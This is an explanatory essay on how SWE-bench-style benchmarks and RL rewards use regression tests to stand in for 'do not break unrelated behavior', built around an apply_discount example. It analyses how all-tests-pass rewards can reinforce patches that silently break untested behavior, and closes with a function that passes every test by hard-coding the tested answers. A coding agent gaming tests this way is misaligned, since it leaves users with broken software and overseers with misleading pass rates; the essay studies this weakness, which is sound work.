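# Regression test suites as a stand-in for "do not break unrelated behavior"

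## Regression tests and coding agents: the basics

A regression test suite is a collection of small automatic checks that developers re-run after changing a program to find out whether they broke anything that used to work. Developers have long relied on these suites, and in the last few years the suites have also become a way to measure and train coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps to carry out a request. Someone who asks an agent for one change expects the rest of the program to keep working, but seldom says so. Benchmarks and training environments enforce that expectation by re-running old tests.

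### Repositories, patches and tests

Developers keep a program's source code in a repository, which is a directory of files together with a history of every change to them. Repositories are often large. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced what became the best-known benchmark for coding agents, built from 12 popular Python projects. Its average task comes with about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting the tests.

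A patch is the set of edits that a person or an agent submits, usually as a short file that specifies which lines of code to change. The developers' own patches in SWE-bench edit about 33 lines on average, in one or two files. The rest of the code stays the same, but its behavior may change, because functions call one another and an edit to one can change the results of many others.

Tests exist to catch this. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter on how Google tests its software, describes an automated test as a small piece of code that calls one part of a larger system, usually with a known input, and verifies the result. In Bender's example, a test has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is -3. The line that checks the answer is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass, so any other answer makes the test fail.

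A test checks a piece of a program's behavior. Google's guidance on unit tests (tests of a single function or other small part) defines a behavior as a guarantee about how a system will respond to certain inputs when it is in a certain state. In one of its examples, a bank rejects an attempt to withdraw money from an empty account. A program has many such behaviors, most of which nobody has written down. Each test checks one of them, usually on one or two inputs.

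A regression is behavior that worked before a change but not after it. A regression suite is the set of tests developers re-run to look for regressions.

### How suites grow

Most teams build their regression suite gradually rather than from a complete list of what their program should do. Many of the tests come from bug fixes. A developer writes a test that fails while the bug is present, fixes the code, and confirms that the test now passes. The test then stays in the suite permanently to catch the bug if it returns.

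In *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests*, Hora and Fraser (2026) searched 15 popular Python systems, with about 121,000 test methods in total, for tests that reproduce bugs. They found 642, in ten of the systems, and 95% of them each reproduce just one bug. The true number of bug-reproducing tests is surely higher, since they counted only tests that developers had labeled with a bug's number in the name or a comment.

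Some projects require this practice. The developers of the SQLite database engine do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added tests that would reveal it, a rule that has produced thousands of tests over the years. SQLite is an extreme case, with 590 times as much test code as program code. Before submitting a change, its developers typically run a subset of about 300,000 test cases, which takes a few minutes.

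New features are the other source of tests. Google expects every code change to include them. Bender traces this policy to the team behind the company's search server, which in 2005 was releasing so many bugs that at one point it had to roll back more than 80% of its releases. Within a year of requiring tests with all new code, the team had halved its emergency releases while making a record number of changes. This is a company's account of its own success, without a comparison group, but few working programmers would be surprised that the tests helped.

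A suite can detect regressions only if the old tests stay unchanged. Google's guidance is that refactoring, fixing a bug or adding a feature should not require changes to existing tests, and that only a deliberate change to existing behavior should. If that holds, an old test that fails after an unrelated change is good evidence that the change broke something.

The converse is much weaker, because a suite that has grown in this way reflects the bugs people happened to report and the features they thought to check. Google tells new engineers who ask what to test that they should test everything they don't want to break. If another team's change passes all of a product's tests but still breaks the product, Google makes the product's own team repair the damage and write the missing tests.

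### Coding agents and graders

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent always means evaluating the two together.

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The agent has up to 150 steps in which it can run commands, edit files, and submit its work, which ends the attempt. In one task, it has to restore an old interface that a machine-learning library had dropped. It is told to reproduce the failure first, keep its changes small, and check edge cases afterwards.

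A grader is the program that decides whether the result counts as a success. In SWE-bench, the grader applies the agent's patch to the repository and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the developers' own patch and pass after it, so they check whether the agent did what the request asked. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after that patch, so they check whether existing behavior still works. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent sees the request text and the code but not the tests, and both sets must pass.

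A submission succeeds only if it passes every test. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole repositories from scratch, an agent can pass 387 of 388 hidden tests on one task and still fail. Of 121 submissions that did not pass every test, 95 passed at least 90% of them.

A benchmark score is the percentage of tasks on which the grader returned a pass. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness. When almost every patch passes, it is important to know what a pass shows about the patch.

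### The apply_discount example

A very small program is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that an online shop has a function, `apply_discount(price, d)`, which subtracts `d` dollars from a price and never returns less than 0:

```python
def apply_discount(price, d):
    return max(0, price - d)
```

The `max` is the floor. A customer who uses an eight-dollar voucher on a five-dollar item pays nothing, and the shop does not owe the customer the difference. The repository has two tests of the function:

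```python
assert apply_discount(50, 5) == 45
assert apply_discount(50, 0) == 50
```

Now someone asks a coding agent to make the function accept percentages, as strings such as `"10%"`. The grader holds one new test for the request:

```python
assert apply_discount(50, "10%") == 45
```

Patch A adds the string case and leaves the rest alone:

```python
def apply_discount(price, d):
    if isinstance(d, str):
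        d = price * float(d.rstrip("%")) / 100
    return max(0, price - d)
```

Patch B rewrites the function, and the floor disappears along the way:

```python
def apply_discount(price, d):
    is_percent = str(d).endswith("%")
    amount = price * float(d[:-1]) / 100 if is_percent else d
    return price - amount
```

The new test fails on the original code, because Python cannot subtract text from a number, and passes under either patch. The two old tests pass on the original code and under either patch. All three tests pass with each patch, so the grader accepts both. But `apply_discount(5, 8)`, which used to return 0, now returns -3 under Patch B, so the shop pays the customer when a discount is larger than the price.

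A and B are both plausible patches, meaning that they pass every test the grader runs, whether or not they are correct. The old tests miss the regression because the discount is smaller than the price in every one. They run the line that contains the floor, but the floor never changes the answer. As Bender notes, executing a line of code is different from verifying that it worked.

The request for percentage discounts carried an unstated requirement to leave unchanged whatever it does not call for changing. This is the preservation constraint, and Patch B violates it. Under Google's rule, the shop's developers should have written a test for the price floor if they wanted to keep it. That is a sensible way to divide work among colleagues, since it gives every team a reason to write tests. But the missing test does not make -3 a correct price, and nobody who asked for percentage discounts would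 accept it as part of the job.

### The verdict as a training reward

If a benchmark accepts Patch B, one task is scored incorrectly. The same verdict has a larger effect when it is used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, treats a passing test suite as a measurable outcome and says that optimizing for such outcomes aligns what the agent learns with the goal of the task.

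Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call the all-tests-pass reward a standard recipe for training software agents. If *o*₁ is 1 when the first test passes and 0 when it fails, and likewise for the other tests up to *o*ₘ, then the reward for a patch is the product

*R* = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₘ

which is 1 if every test passes and 0 if even one fails. Zhang and colleagues use the rule for tasks that add features to a repository, with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests both in the product. The raw material for such training is plentiful. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a pipeline that turned real bug reports and feature requests into more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, and extracted both kinds of test for them automatically.

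A softer reward is the share of tests that pass. An agent can earn most of it without changing anything, because old tests usually far outnumber new ones. In the `apply_discount` task, an agent that changes nothing already passes two of the three tests. With fifty old tests and one new one, it would earn 98% of the reward. Xu and colleagues found that training on the plain share of passing tests soon collapsed, while the all-or-nothing reward raised their model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0% to 34.6%. Their own method, which gives more weight to tests that fewer of the attempted patches pass, reached 38.3%.

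None of these rewards distinguishes Patch A from Patch B. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues use, the model makes eight attempts at each task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. If one attempt produces Patch A, one produces Patch B, and six fail, then A and B each have an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failed attempt has an advantage of 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. Training therefore reinforces A and B equally and discourages the other six attempts. The weighting that Xu and colleagues propose doesn't separate A from B either, because it groups patches that pass the same tests and gives them the same final score.

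Both patches earn the same reward, so training does not necessarily teach the model to drop floors. The model may well have learned a habit of small, careful edits from human code, and that habit may survive training. But the reward does nothing to preserve it. If wholesale rewriting passed the tests slightly more often, training would reinforce such rewriting even when it broke untested behavior.

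The usual precautions against cheating don't address this problem either. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building training tasks from existing code, keeps the tests outside the agent's environment until grading. Zhang and colleagues restore protected test files before running them, in case the agent has altered the test logic. Patch B doesn't change the tests, and an agent could write it without knowing anything about them.

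The example raises two questions. The first is what the two old tests were standing in for. The shop wanted more than the answers to `apply_discount(50, 5)` and `apply_discount(50, 0)`, but it is not obvious how much more, or whether any set of tests could express it. The second is how an agent behaves when its reward depends on the tests alone.

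## How SWE-bench selects and scores tests of existing behavior

In the `apply_discount` example, the two old tests were already chosen. A benchmark with thousands of tasks needs a procedure for choosing such tests, and SWE-bench does it automatically, from changes that developers have already made. Later benchmarks and training sets have largely copied this procedure, so its details affect them too.

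### From a pull request to a task

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which the maintainers can merge or reject. It often resolves an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on the project's page. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept the roughly 11,400 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that edited at least one test file.

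Each of these pull requests is a candidate task. The issue text becomes the request, and the agent starts from the repository as it stood before the change. A script splits the pull request into a test patch, which contains the edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path, and a reference patch, which contains all other edits.

The next step decides which tests count. The procedure installs the old repository, adds the test patch, and runs every test in the files that the test patch edits. Then it applies the reference patch and runs the same files again. Each test falls into one of four groups:

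| Group | Before the reference patch | After the reference patch | Use in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass | Fails | Passes | Checks the request |
| Pass-to-pass | Passes | Passes | Checks existing behavior |
| Fail-to-fail | Fails | Fails | None |
| Pass-to-fail | Passes | Fails | None |

Suppose the shop's developers had merged Patch A with the percentage test, and all three tests are in `test_discount.py`. The percentage test is then fail-to-pass and the two old tests are pass-to-pass. If the file also had an old test checking that the function rejects text such as `"10%"`, that test would pass before the reference patch and fail after it, so the grader would ignore it. This is correct, because the request was to accept such text.

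In effect, the reference patch determines which old behavior an agent may change, so nobody has to list what the request permits. But if the developers' patch broke a test by accident, the grader excludes that test too.

Pass-to-pass tests are usually, but not always, older than the test patch. The patch is in place during both runs, so a new test that already passes on the old code also becomes a pass-to-pass test.

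Jimenez and colleagues dropped candidates that failed to install or had no fail-to-pass test. They also dropped those whose tests relied on function names introduced only in the reference patch, which an agent could hardly guess. This left the 2,294 tasks of the original 2023 benchmark. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, but the numbers vary widely. Tasks from the web framework Flask average 32.5 pass-to-pass tests, and those from the plotting library Matplotlib average 242.4.

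### The scoring rule

To grade an agent's patch, SWE-bench restores the old repository, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the same test files. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, this happens inside a Docker container, an isolated copy of the software the task needs, so that results don't depend on which machine runs the tests.

Let *F* be the set of fail-to-pass tests and *P* the set of pass-to-pass tests. For each test *t*, let *o*ₜ be 1 if the log of the run lists *t* as passed. Let it be 0 if the log lists any other result or doesn't mention *t* at all. The score is

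*S* = 1 if *o*ₜ = 1 for every *t* in *F* ∪ *P*, and *S* = 0 otherwise.

This is the all-tests-pass product again, with the added provision that a missing test counts as failed. Patches A and B each score 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. But consider Patch C, from an agent that treats every discount as a percentage:

```python
def apply_discount(price, d):
    percent = float(str(d).rstrip("%"))
    return max(0, price - price * percent / 100)
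```

The patch passes the percentage test and still returns 50 when the discount is 0. But `apply_discount(50, 5)` now returns 47.5 instead of 45. This fails one of the old pass-to-pass tests, which exist to catch this kind of regression, so the patch scores 0.

The provision for missing tests matters when a patch prevents tests from running. If an agent leaves a bracket unclosed, Python cannot load the function and none of the three tests runs. A grader that looked only for reported failures of these tests could find none and accept the patch.

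The current grader keeps the rule with a few amendments, which SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents along with the source code. In the original version, any result other than a pass counted as a failure. Now a pass-to-pass test that the test runner skips counts as preserved, so a patch that caused old tests to be skipped would not fail the task for that reason. A skipped fail-to-pass test still counts as a failure. For six JavaScript projects, including ESLint and Chart.js, only an explicit failure counts against a patch, so a missing test is not penalized as long as the suite ran. If a task has no pass-to-pass tests, its score for existing behavior is 1.

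Each of these small exceptions makes the check on existing behavior easier to pass. SWE-bench's developers still maintain the grader and released *swebench 5.0.2* (2026), a version of the package that contains it, in August.

### Six outcomes

Very different patches can score 0. Jimenez and colleagues sort patches into six outcomes by how many tests of each kind pass. The last column of the table gives their results for Claude 2, which produced 1,078 usable patches when given the files that the reference patch edits.

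| Outcome | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Claude 2 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | All | All | 110 |
| Breaking resolved | All | Not all | 26 |
| Partially resolved | Some | All | 15 |
| Work in progress | Some | Not all | 20 |
| No-op | None | All | 471 |
| Regression | None | Not all | 436 |

Only "resolved" earns a point. Patch C is "breaking resolved" because it does what the request asked but breaks an old test. Of the 136 Claude 2 patches that passed every fail-to-pass test, 26 (19%) were "breaking resolved", and a grader without pass-to-pass tests would have accepted all 26. "Partially resolved" and "work in progress" are possible only when a task has at least two fail-to-pass tests, as 40% of tasks do.

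Two of the labels are misleading. "Regression" is narrower here than in ordinary use, because a "breaking resolved" patch also causes a regression. "No-op" describes the test results, not the patch. If an agent removes the price floor from `apply_discount` and doesn't add support for percentages, the new test fails and both old tests pass. The patch is a no-op by this definition, even though the function can now return a negative price.

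### Tests in other files

The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, not the repository's whole test suite, as Brand and Denain (2025) also point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* SWE-bench's own reference page overstates this step by listing it as running "the repository's test suite".

The selection can be narrow. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reports that `HuberRegressor`, which fits a line to data with outliers, crashes when its inputs are true/false values. One fail-to-pass test checks for that crash, and nine pass-to-pass tests check other behavior of `HuberRegressor`, such as how it handles sparse data. Scikit-learn has around 361,000 lines of code, but nine tests of one tool may well be enough for a repair confined to that tool.

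They are less likely to be enough when other code depends on the function that the agent edits. Suppose the shop has a checkout page that calls `apply_discount`, and `test_checkout.py` contains this test:

```python
assert checkout_total(5, voucher=8) == 0
```

Patch B makes this test fail. A developer who ran the full suite would see the failure, but the grader doesn't run `test_checkout.py` because the pull request never edited it. Patch B therefore passes grading even though, in this version of the example, the shop's developers followed Google's rule and wrote a test for the price floor.

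Jimenez and colleagues looked at patches that passed some tests and failed others, and found that many fixed the immediate issue but failed to account for other modules that used the changed code. Those modules often have their own test files. Brand and Denain cite work in which researchers ran the full test suites and found regressions that the usual selection of tests had missed.

The test selection keeps grading fast. A 16-core machine can grade SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, in about half an hour, according to an estimate on SWE-bench's reference page. This speed matters when training requires grading hundreds of thousands of patches.

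### The empty patch

A pass-to-pass test passes on the old code by definition, so an agent that submits no changes passes all of them, apart from tests that give inconsistent results between runs. The pass-to-pass tests alone therefore cannot distinguish an agent that worked carefully from one that did nothing, which is why SWE-bench also requires the fail-to-pass tests to pass.

The same weakness helps explain why Xu and colleagues' training collapsed when they used the plain share of passing tests as the reward. This reward encourages a model to leave the code alone. Among patches that changed anything, the average penalty for breaking old tests was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress on the request, and patches that left the share unchanged received 58.3% of the positive training signals.

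One remedy that they tried was to compute the share separately for each set and combine the two. If *f* is the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass and *p* the share of pass-to-pass tests, the reward is their harmonic mean:

*R* = 2*fp* / (*f* + *p*)

An empty patch has *f* = 0 and *p* = 1, so it earns 0. Patch C has *f* = 1 and *p* = 1/2, so it earns 2/3. Patches A and B both earn 1. Training with this reward did not collapse, but the resulting model scored 34.5% on SWE-bench Verified, no better than the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

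### What "hidden" means

The agent starts with the repository as it was before the pull request, including the test files already there. It can therefore see most of the old tests it is graded on, but not the new ones. This makes it misleading to call the graded tests hidden, as people often do, or to say that the agent does not see them, as OpenAI did in 2024.

The benchmark withholds the test patch and the two lists of test names from the agent. The agent can still read and run the pass-to-pass tests already in the repository, but it cannot see those that the pull request added or the new versions of those it rewrote. In the scikit-learn task, the agent cannot see the new test of true/false inputs, but it can open the existing test file for `HuberRegressor` and run the tests in it. Xu and colleagues do the same in their training runs, where the agent can read and run the repository's existing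 tests while the added tests stay in the grader.

In 2023 this made little difference, because the models Jimenez and colleagues evaluated wrote each patch in a single attempt and could not run code. The researchers suggested letting models run the existing tests and then decide whether to keep editing. Coding agents now do this routinely, so they can find and fix most pass-to-pass failures before submitting.

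The agent isn't told which of the existing tests the grader will run, though it could often guess from the file names. To be sure of passing, it has to keep the whole suite passing, including files such as `test_checkout.py` that the grader won't run. This partly makes up for the narrow selection of tests, but only if the agent runs the full suite.

It also depends on the lists staying unknown, but SWE-bench's lists are in a public dataset. Brand and Denain think it is safe to assume that current models have trained on these repositories and even on the issues themselves.

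### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's subset, SWE-bench Verified, uses the same rule. OpenAI selected its 500 tasks by having 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three developers judging each task. They rated whether the issue was clear enough and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded most of the tasks on these or other grounds. Neither rating concerned the pass-to-pass tests, although reviewers could mention other problems in a comment. A task's inclusion in Verified is therefore little evidence of how well its tests protect existing behavior.

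The tasks are also small. Brand and Denain report that 87% are bug fixes and nearly half come from the web framework Django. They also report that reviewers expected about nine in ten to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. In tasks rated at under 15 minutes, the reference patch changes five lines on average. A five-line fix offers few opportunities to break something else, so a high score is only weak evidence about how an agent handles large changes.

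SWE-Bench Pro has larger ones. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with reference patches that average 107 lines across about four files. They divided the tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Private, to check for overfitting later |
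| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | Private, with published results |

Deng and colleagues built tasks in the familiar way, by splitting the difference between two consecutive versions of a repository into a test patch and a reference patch. They ran the tests several times with the reference patch applied and dropped tasks with inconsistent results, which keeps agents from failing a task because of an unreliable test. Human reviewers then checked the fail-to-pass tests and removed any that were irrelevant or too broad. As with Verified, reviewers did not check the pass-to-pass tests in this way.

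Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public page, gives the second half of the scoring rule under the heading "No Regressions". A patch "must not break any existing functionality", and the benchmark checks this by requiring that all pass-to-pass tests still pass. The requirement is much stronger than the check, as Patch B shows.

### The same rule as a training reward

Training environments use the same rule with few changes. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model on tasks from several public collections, each packaged with the software needed to run its tests. The model earns the reward only if it passes every test in both sets, as in SWE-bench's evaluation. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%.

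Song and colleagues had to adjust the scoring for attempts that ran out of time or steps. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ended this way and scored zero. But when the researchers graded the unfinished work, they found that about 24% of these attempts had already solved the task. Some agents had kept rewriting and re-running their own tests instead of submitting. The researchers now grade the agent's work as it stands at the limit and multiply the score by 0.5. They exclude attempts that fail because a container did not start.

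The adjustment penalizes slow work, even when it is slow because it is careful. Song and colleagues make four attempts at each task and calculate each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other three from its own. Suppose one attempt submits Patch B on time, another arrives at Patch A but reaches the limit while still checking edge cases, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The advantage is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83, for Patch B and 0.5 − 1/3, or about 0.17, for Patch A. In this group, training would reinforce Patch B, which removed the price floor, about five times as strongly as Patch A, which kept it.

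## What "do not break unrelated behavior" means, and how far tests can express it

Patch B is bad because it violates the preservation constraint. We need to define this constraint more exactly before we can judge how well a test suite enforces it.

### The constraint

Call the program before the change *P* and the program after it *P*′. Let *x* be a situation in which the program can run, meaning its inputs together with any stored data and settings that it uses. Let *e* be a kind of observable effect, such as the value a function returns or a file it writes, and let *P*(*x*, *e*) be the effect of that kind that *P* has in situation *x*. Finally, let *L*, the license, be the set of pairs (*x*, *e*) that the request permits the agent to change. The preservation constraint is then

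*P*′(*x*, *e*) = *P*(*x*, *e*) for every pair (*x*, *e*) that is not in *L*.

For `apply_discount`, *x* is a price and a discount, and the effect is the value returned or the error raised. The request for percentages allows a change when the discount is a string such as `"10%"`, but not when it is a number. Patch B changes the result of `apply_discount(5, 8)`, so it violates the constraint.

The constraint does not apply to behavior that the request licenses the patch to change. Under Patch B, `apply_discount(5, "200%")` returns -5, which is also a wrong price. But the old function raised an error on this input, so there was no working behavior to break. The wrong price is a fault in how Patch B implements the request, which the fail-to-pass tests should catch.

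A change belongs in *L* if the request asks for it, or if an acceptable way of carrying out the request needs it. The main difficulty is deciding what the request needs.

The constraint is about a program's behavior, so an agent could rewrite every line and satisfy it, or delete one call to `max` and violate it. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 successful patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified. They split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time, re-ran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded by this measure.

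They then had a language model write extra calls to the affected code, to see whether the unneeded blocks did anything. About 89% of the blocks they checked changed the program's behavior, for example by raising an error on some nearby input. The other 11%, such as a check that duplicated an existing one, had no effect. Only blocks that change behavior can violate the constraint, and some of those may still be within the license, because the tests do not cover everything a request needs.

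### What counts as unrelated

File boundaries don't determine which behavior is unrelated to a request. The price floor that Patch B removes is unrelated, even though it is inside the function that the request names. A change in another file's behavior can also be part of the job. Once `apply_discount` accepts percentages, a checkout page that calls it can accept them too, so `checkout_total(50, voucher="10%")` returns 45 instead of raising an error, as the shop presumably wants.

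Unrelated behavior can't be defined as whatever the request doesn't mention, either. The request mentions `apply_discount`, yet most of what that function does has to stay the same. A good patch also updates the shop's help page, which the request doesn't mention, because its list of the kinds of discount staff can enter is now out of date.

### The frame problem

Researchers who tried to describe actions in formal logic ran into the same difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969 as the frame problem. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy describes it as the problem of giving rules for the effects of actions without having to state everything that doesn't change.

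The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the frame problem with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new color, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. But only its position follows from the rules, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its color.

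One solution is to add frame axioms, which are statements that an action doesn't change a property. For example, moving an object doesn't change its color. With *M* actions and *N* properties, this takes almost *M* × *N* axioms, so even a small world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter pointed out in 1995 that specifications of software procedures have the same problem. Suppose a bank specifies that withdrawing $20 from an account reduces its balance by $20. A program that also emptied every other account would meet this specification, because nothing in it requires the other balances to stay the same. Similarly, people usually tell a coding agent only what should change.

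Logicians addressed the problem with a default they call the common sense law of inertia, which is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The preservation constraint applies this default to requests, with *L* as the set of exceptions. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because a new fact never removes an old conclusion. For example, someone using it who had concluded that moving an object leaves its color unchanged could not retract this on learning that the object went into a pot of paint. Researchers have since developed logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn, and according to the encyclopedia the technical problem is more or less solved.

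Finding the exceptions is harder. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The teapot stays where it was, but any spoon in the cup moves too. Like the spoon, the shop's help page has to change even though nobody mentioned it. To find such exceptions, an agent has to know what depends on the code it edits and which consequences matter for this request.

Another question is which properties to count. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. The law of inertia is plausible only if we exclude properties like being a fridgeon.

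Almost any edit to a program changes properties that people record, such as a file's size, its checksum (a number computed from its contents), and the line numbers in error reports. If these count as observable effects, hardly any patch satisfies the preservation constraint. The definition therefore needs a list of the effects that count, which someone has to choose.

### Hard cases

A bug that users rely on is a common source of disputes. Google's engineers cite Hyrum's law, which holds that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of its documentation. In one of their examples, programmers rely on the order in which a program lists the items in a set, although experts advise against it. Some languages now randomize the order to prevent this, and some code uses the randomized order as a source of random numbers.

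If the request is to fix the bug, the fix is in *L*, even if it breaks code that relied on the bug. A good agent would point out that breakage and let the person making the request weigh it. If the request is about something else, the agent has to leave the bug in place and should report it.

The preservation constraint limits what an agent may change on its own initiative, but the owners can change whatever they like. Google's engineers argue that assuming nothing will change is a large gamble, because a project may then be unable to install an urgent security fix. Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, warns that users can force unwanted backward compatibility on a project.

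Other programs sometimes search for the exact wording of an error message, so an agent shouldn't reword messages for style. But suppose the original `apply_discount` had rejected all text with the message "discount must be a number". That message becomes false once the function accepts percentages, so correcting it is part of the job even though the request doesn't mention it.

The constraint can't require running time to stay exactly the same, because even two runs of the same program take slightly different times. It has to allow some tolerance, such as 10%. A checkout page that used to load in a tenth of a second and now takes ten seconds is broken even if every price is right. The three tests of `apply_discount` would still pass, because none of them measures time.

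A deprecated function is one that its owners have told people to stop using. It still works and may still have users, so an agent that deletes it as clutter while working nearby violates the constraint unless the request calls for the deletion. Google's engineers used to set dates for deleting old components and leave other teams to adapt by then, which worked poorly as the company grew. Since 2012, the team making such a change has had to move internal users to the new version itself or keep the update compatible with the old one.

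### The argument for pass-to-pass tests

A pass-to-pass test works like a frame axiom for a single input. The test `apply_discount(50, 5) == 45` requires this one price to be the same after the change as before. *StatePortal* (2026), which presents a method for testing interactive software, gives the usual interpretation: a pass-to-pass test "states what the repair must leave alone". The argument for reading the tests this way has three steps:

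1. The test records behavior that someone wanted.
2. The test still passes after the reference patch, so the request did not require changing that behavior.
3. A patch that fails the test has therefore done collateral damage, meaning harm that the request neither asked for nor needed.

All three steps are usually right, but each can fail.

### Tests that record accidents

Many tests come from bug reports and planned features, and these record what someone wanted. But programmers also write tests for old code that nobody understands. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers demonstrates this on a function that seems to strip HTML tags from text. He first writes a test that expects the function to return nothing when given "plain text". The test fails, and the failure message shows that the function returned "plain text". He pastes this into the test as the expected result, and the test passes.

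The result is a characterization test, which records what the code does, whether or not it should. Another of Feathers's tests records that the function turns `<>` into empty text. He says that asking whether this is a bug is a trick question, because the answer depends on the context. *empirical characterization testing* (2025), a blog post that repeats his recipe, also warns that the recorded behavior may be neither correct nor desirable.

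Someone could record in this way that the shop's `apply_discount(50, -5)` returns 55. Probably nobody wanted a negative discount to raise the price, but once the test is in the suite, a patch that rejects negative discounts fails it.

Feathers has a good reply to this objection. He once fixed a bug, and users complained because they had thought it was a feature and depended on it. He concludes that a system in production becomes, in a way, its own specification, and that developers need to know when they are changing its behavior, whether or not they think it is right. The first step can therefore make the weaker claim that the test records behavior someone may rely on. This is enough, because the preservation constraint doesn't require the old behavior to be good. An agent that wants to reject negative discounts can suggest the change to the shop.

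The reply does not hold for tests that check only things users cannot notice. Google's guidance describes a test that creates a user account and checks that the program called the database function `put`. If a developer switches to another function that writes an equivalent record, the test fails even though the software works as before. The test also misses a bug that deletes the record right after the program writes it. Google calls a test brittle if it fails after a harmless change. It recommends that tests use the software as its users would, here by creating the account and then looking it up.

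### When another solution needs a different change

The second step depends on the reference patch, so a different patch can give a different result. As *StatePortal* points out, "pass-to-pass" describes a test relative to two particular versions of a program, not the test's code alone.

Suppose the shop has an old test that checks that `apply_discount(50, "10")`, without a percent sign, raises an error. Patch A breaks this test because it removes a percent sign only if there is one, so it reads `"10"` as 10% and returns 45. If the developers merged Patch A, the old test is pass-to-fail and the grader ignores it.

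But suppose they merged a version of Patch B with the price floor restored. That version treats a string as a percentage only if it ends in a percent sign, so `"10"` still raises an error. The old test is now a pass-to-pass test, and an agent that submits Patch A fails the task. Both reference patches are reasonable readings of a request to accept "strings such as `"10%"`".

The second step is only that the request didn't *require* the change, which a correct reference patch proves. The third step holds only if the request also didn't *permit* the change. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a similar gap in tests of the request itself, where a different valid fix can fail a test that depends on an interface or message specific to the reference patch.

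One defense of the tests is that an agent should keep the old behavior when in doubt. The reference patch shows that this is possible, and the agent can usually read and run the old test. This defense is convincing for `"10"`. Patch A would need only one more condition to keep the error, and the error is useful because someone who types `"10"` may well mean ten dollars.

The argument is less convincing if keeping the old behavior rules out a better solution. Suppose the task is to make lookups in a set faster. The developers tune the existing code without changing the order of the items, but an agent finds a much faster algorithm that does change it. An old test that checks the order then fails. If nobody promised that order, the agent's patch may be the better one, but the grader still rejects it.

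### Failures that the patch did not cause

The third step assumes the patch caused the failure. Python can list the same set of words in a different order each time a program starts, so a test that depends on the order may pass on one run and fail on the next, whatever the patch does. Developers call such tests flaky. Other tests fail because a website is down or a date in the test has passed.

Repeated trial runs, which Deng and colleagues used for SWE-Bench Pro, filter out tests that often fail at random but can miss those that rarely do. Suppose each of 51 pass-to-pass tests, the median number in SWE-bench, fails at random once in a thousand runs. Five trial runs would expose any given test only about 0.5% of the time, but at least one of the 51 would fail on a faultless patch about 5% of the time. To find out whether the patch caused a failure, a grader can re-run the failed test on both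 the old code and the patched code.

With that precaution, a failed pass-to-pass test is good evidence that the patch changed something it should have left alone.

### Why passing is not enough

The preservation constraint covers every situation outside the license, but a suite checks only a finite number of them. If prices and discounts are whole dollars from 0 to 1,000, there are about a million combinations, and the shop's old tests check two. This function passes both of them, and the percentage test as well:

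```python
def apply_discount(price, d):
    answers = {(50, 5): 45, (50, 0): 50, (50, "10%"): 45}
    return answers.get((price, d), 0)
```

The function looks up the three tested answers and makes everything else free. Someone could write a similar function for any finite suite, so no finite suite can establish the constraint by itself.

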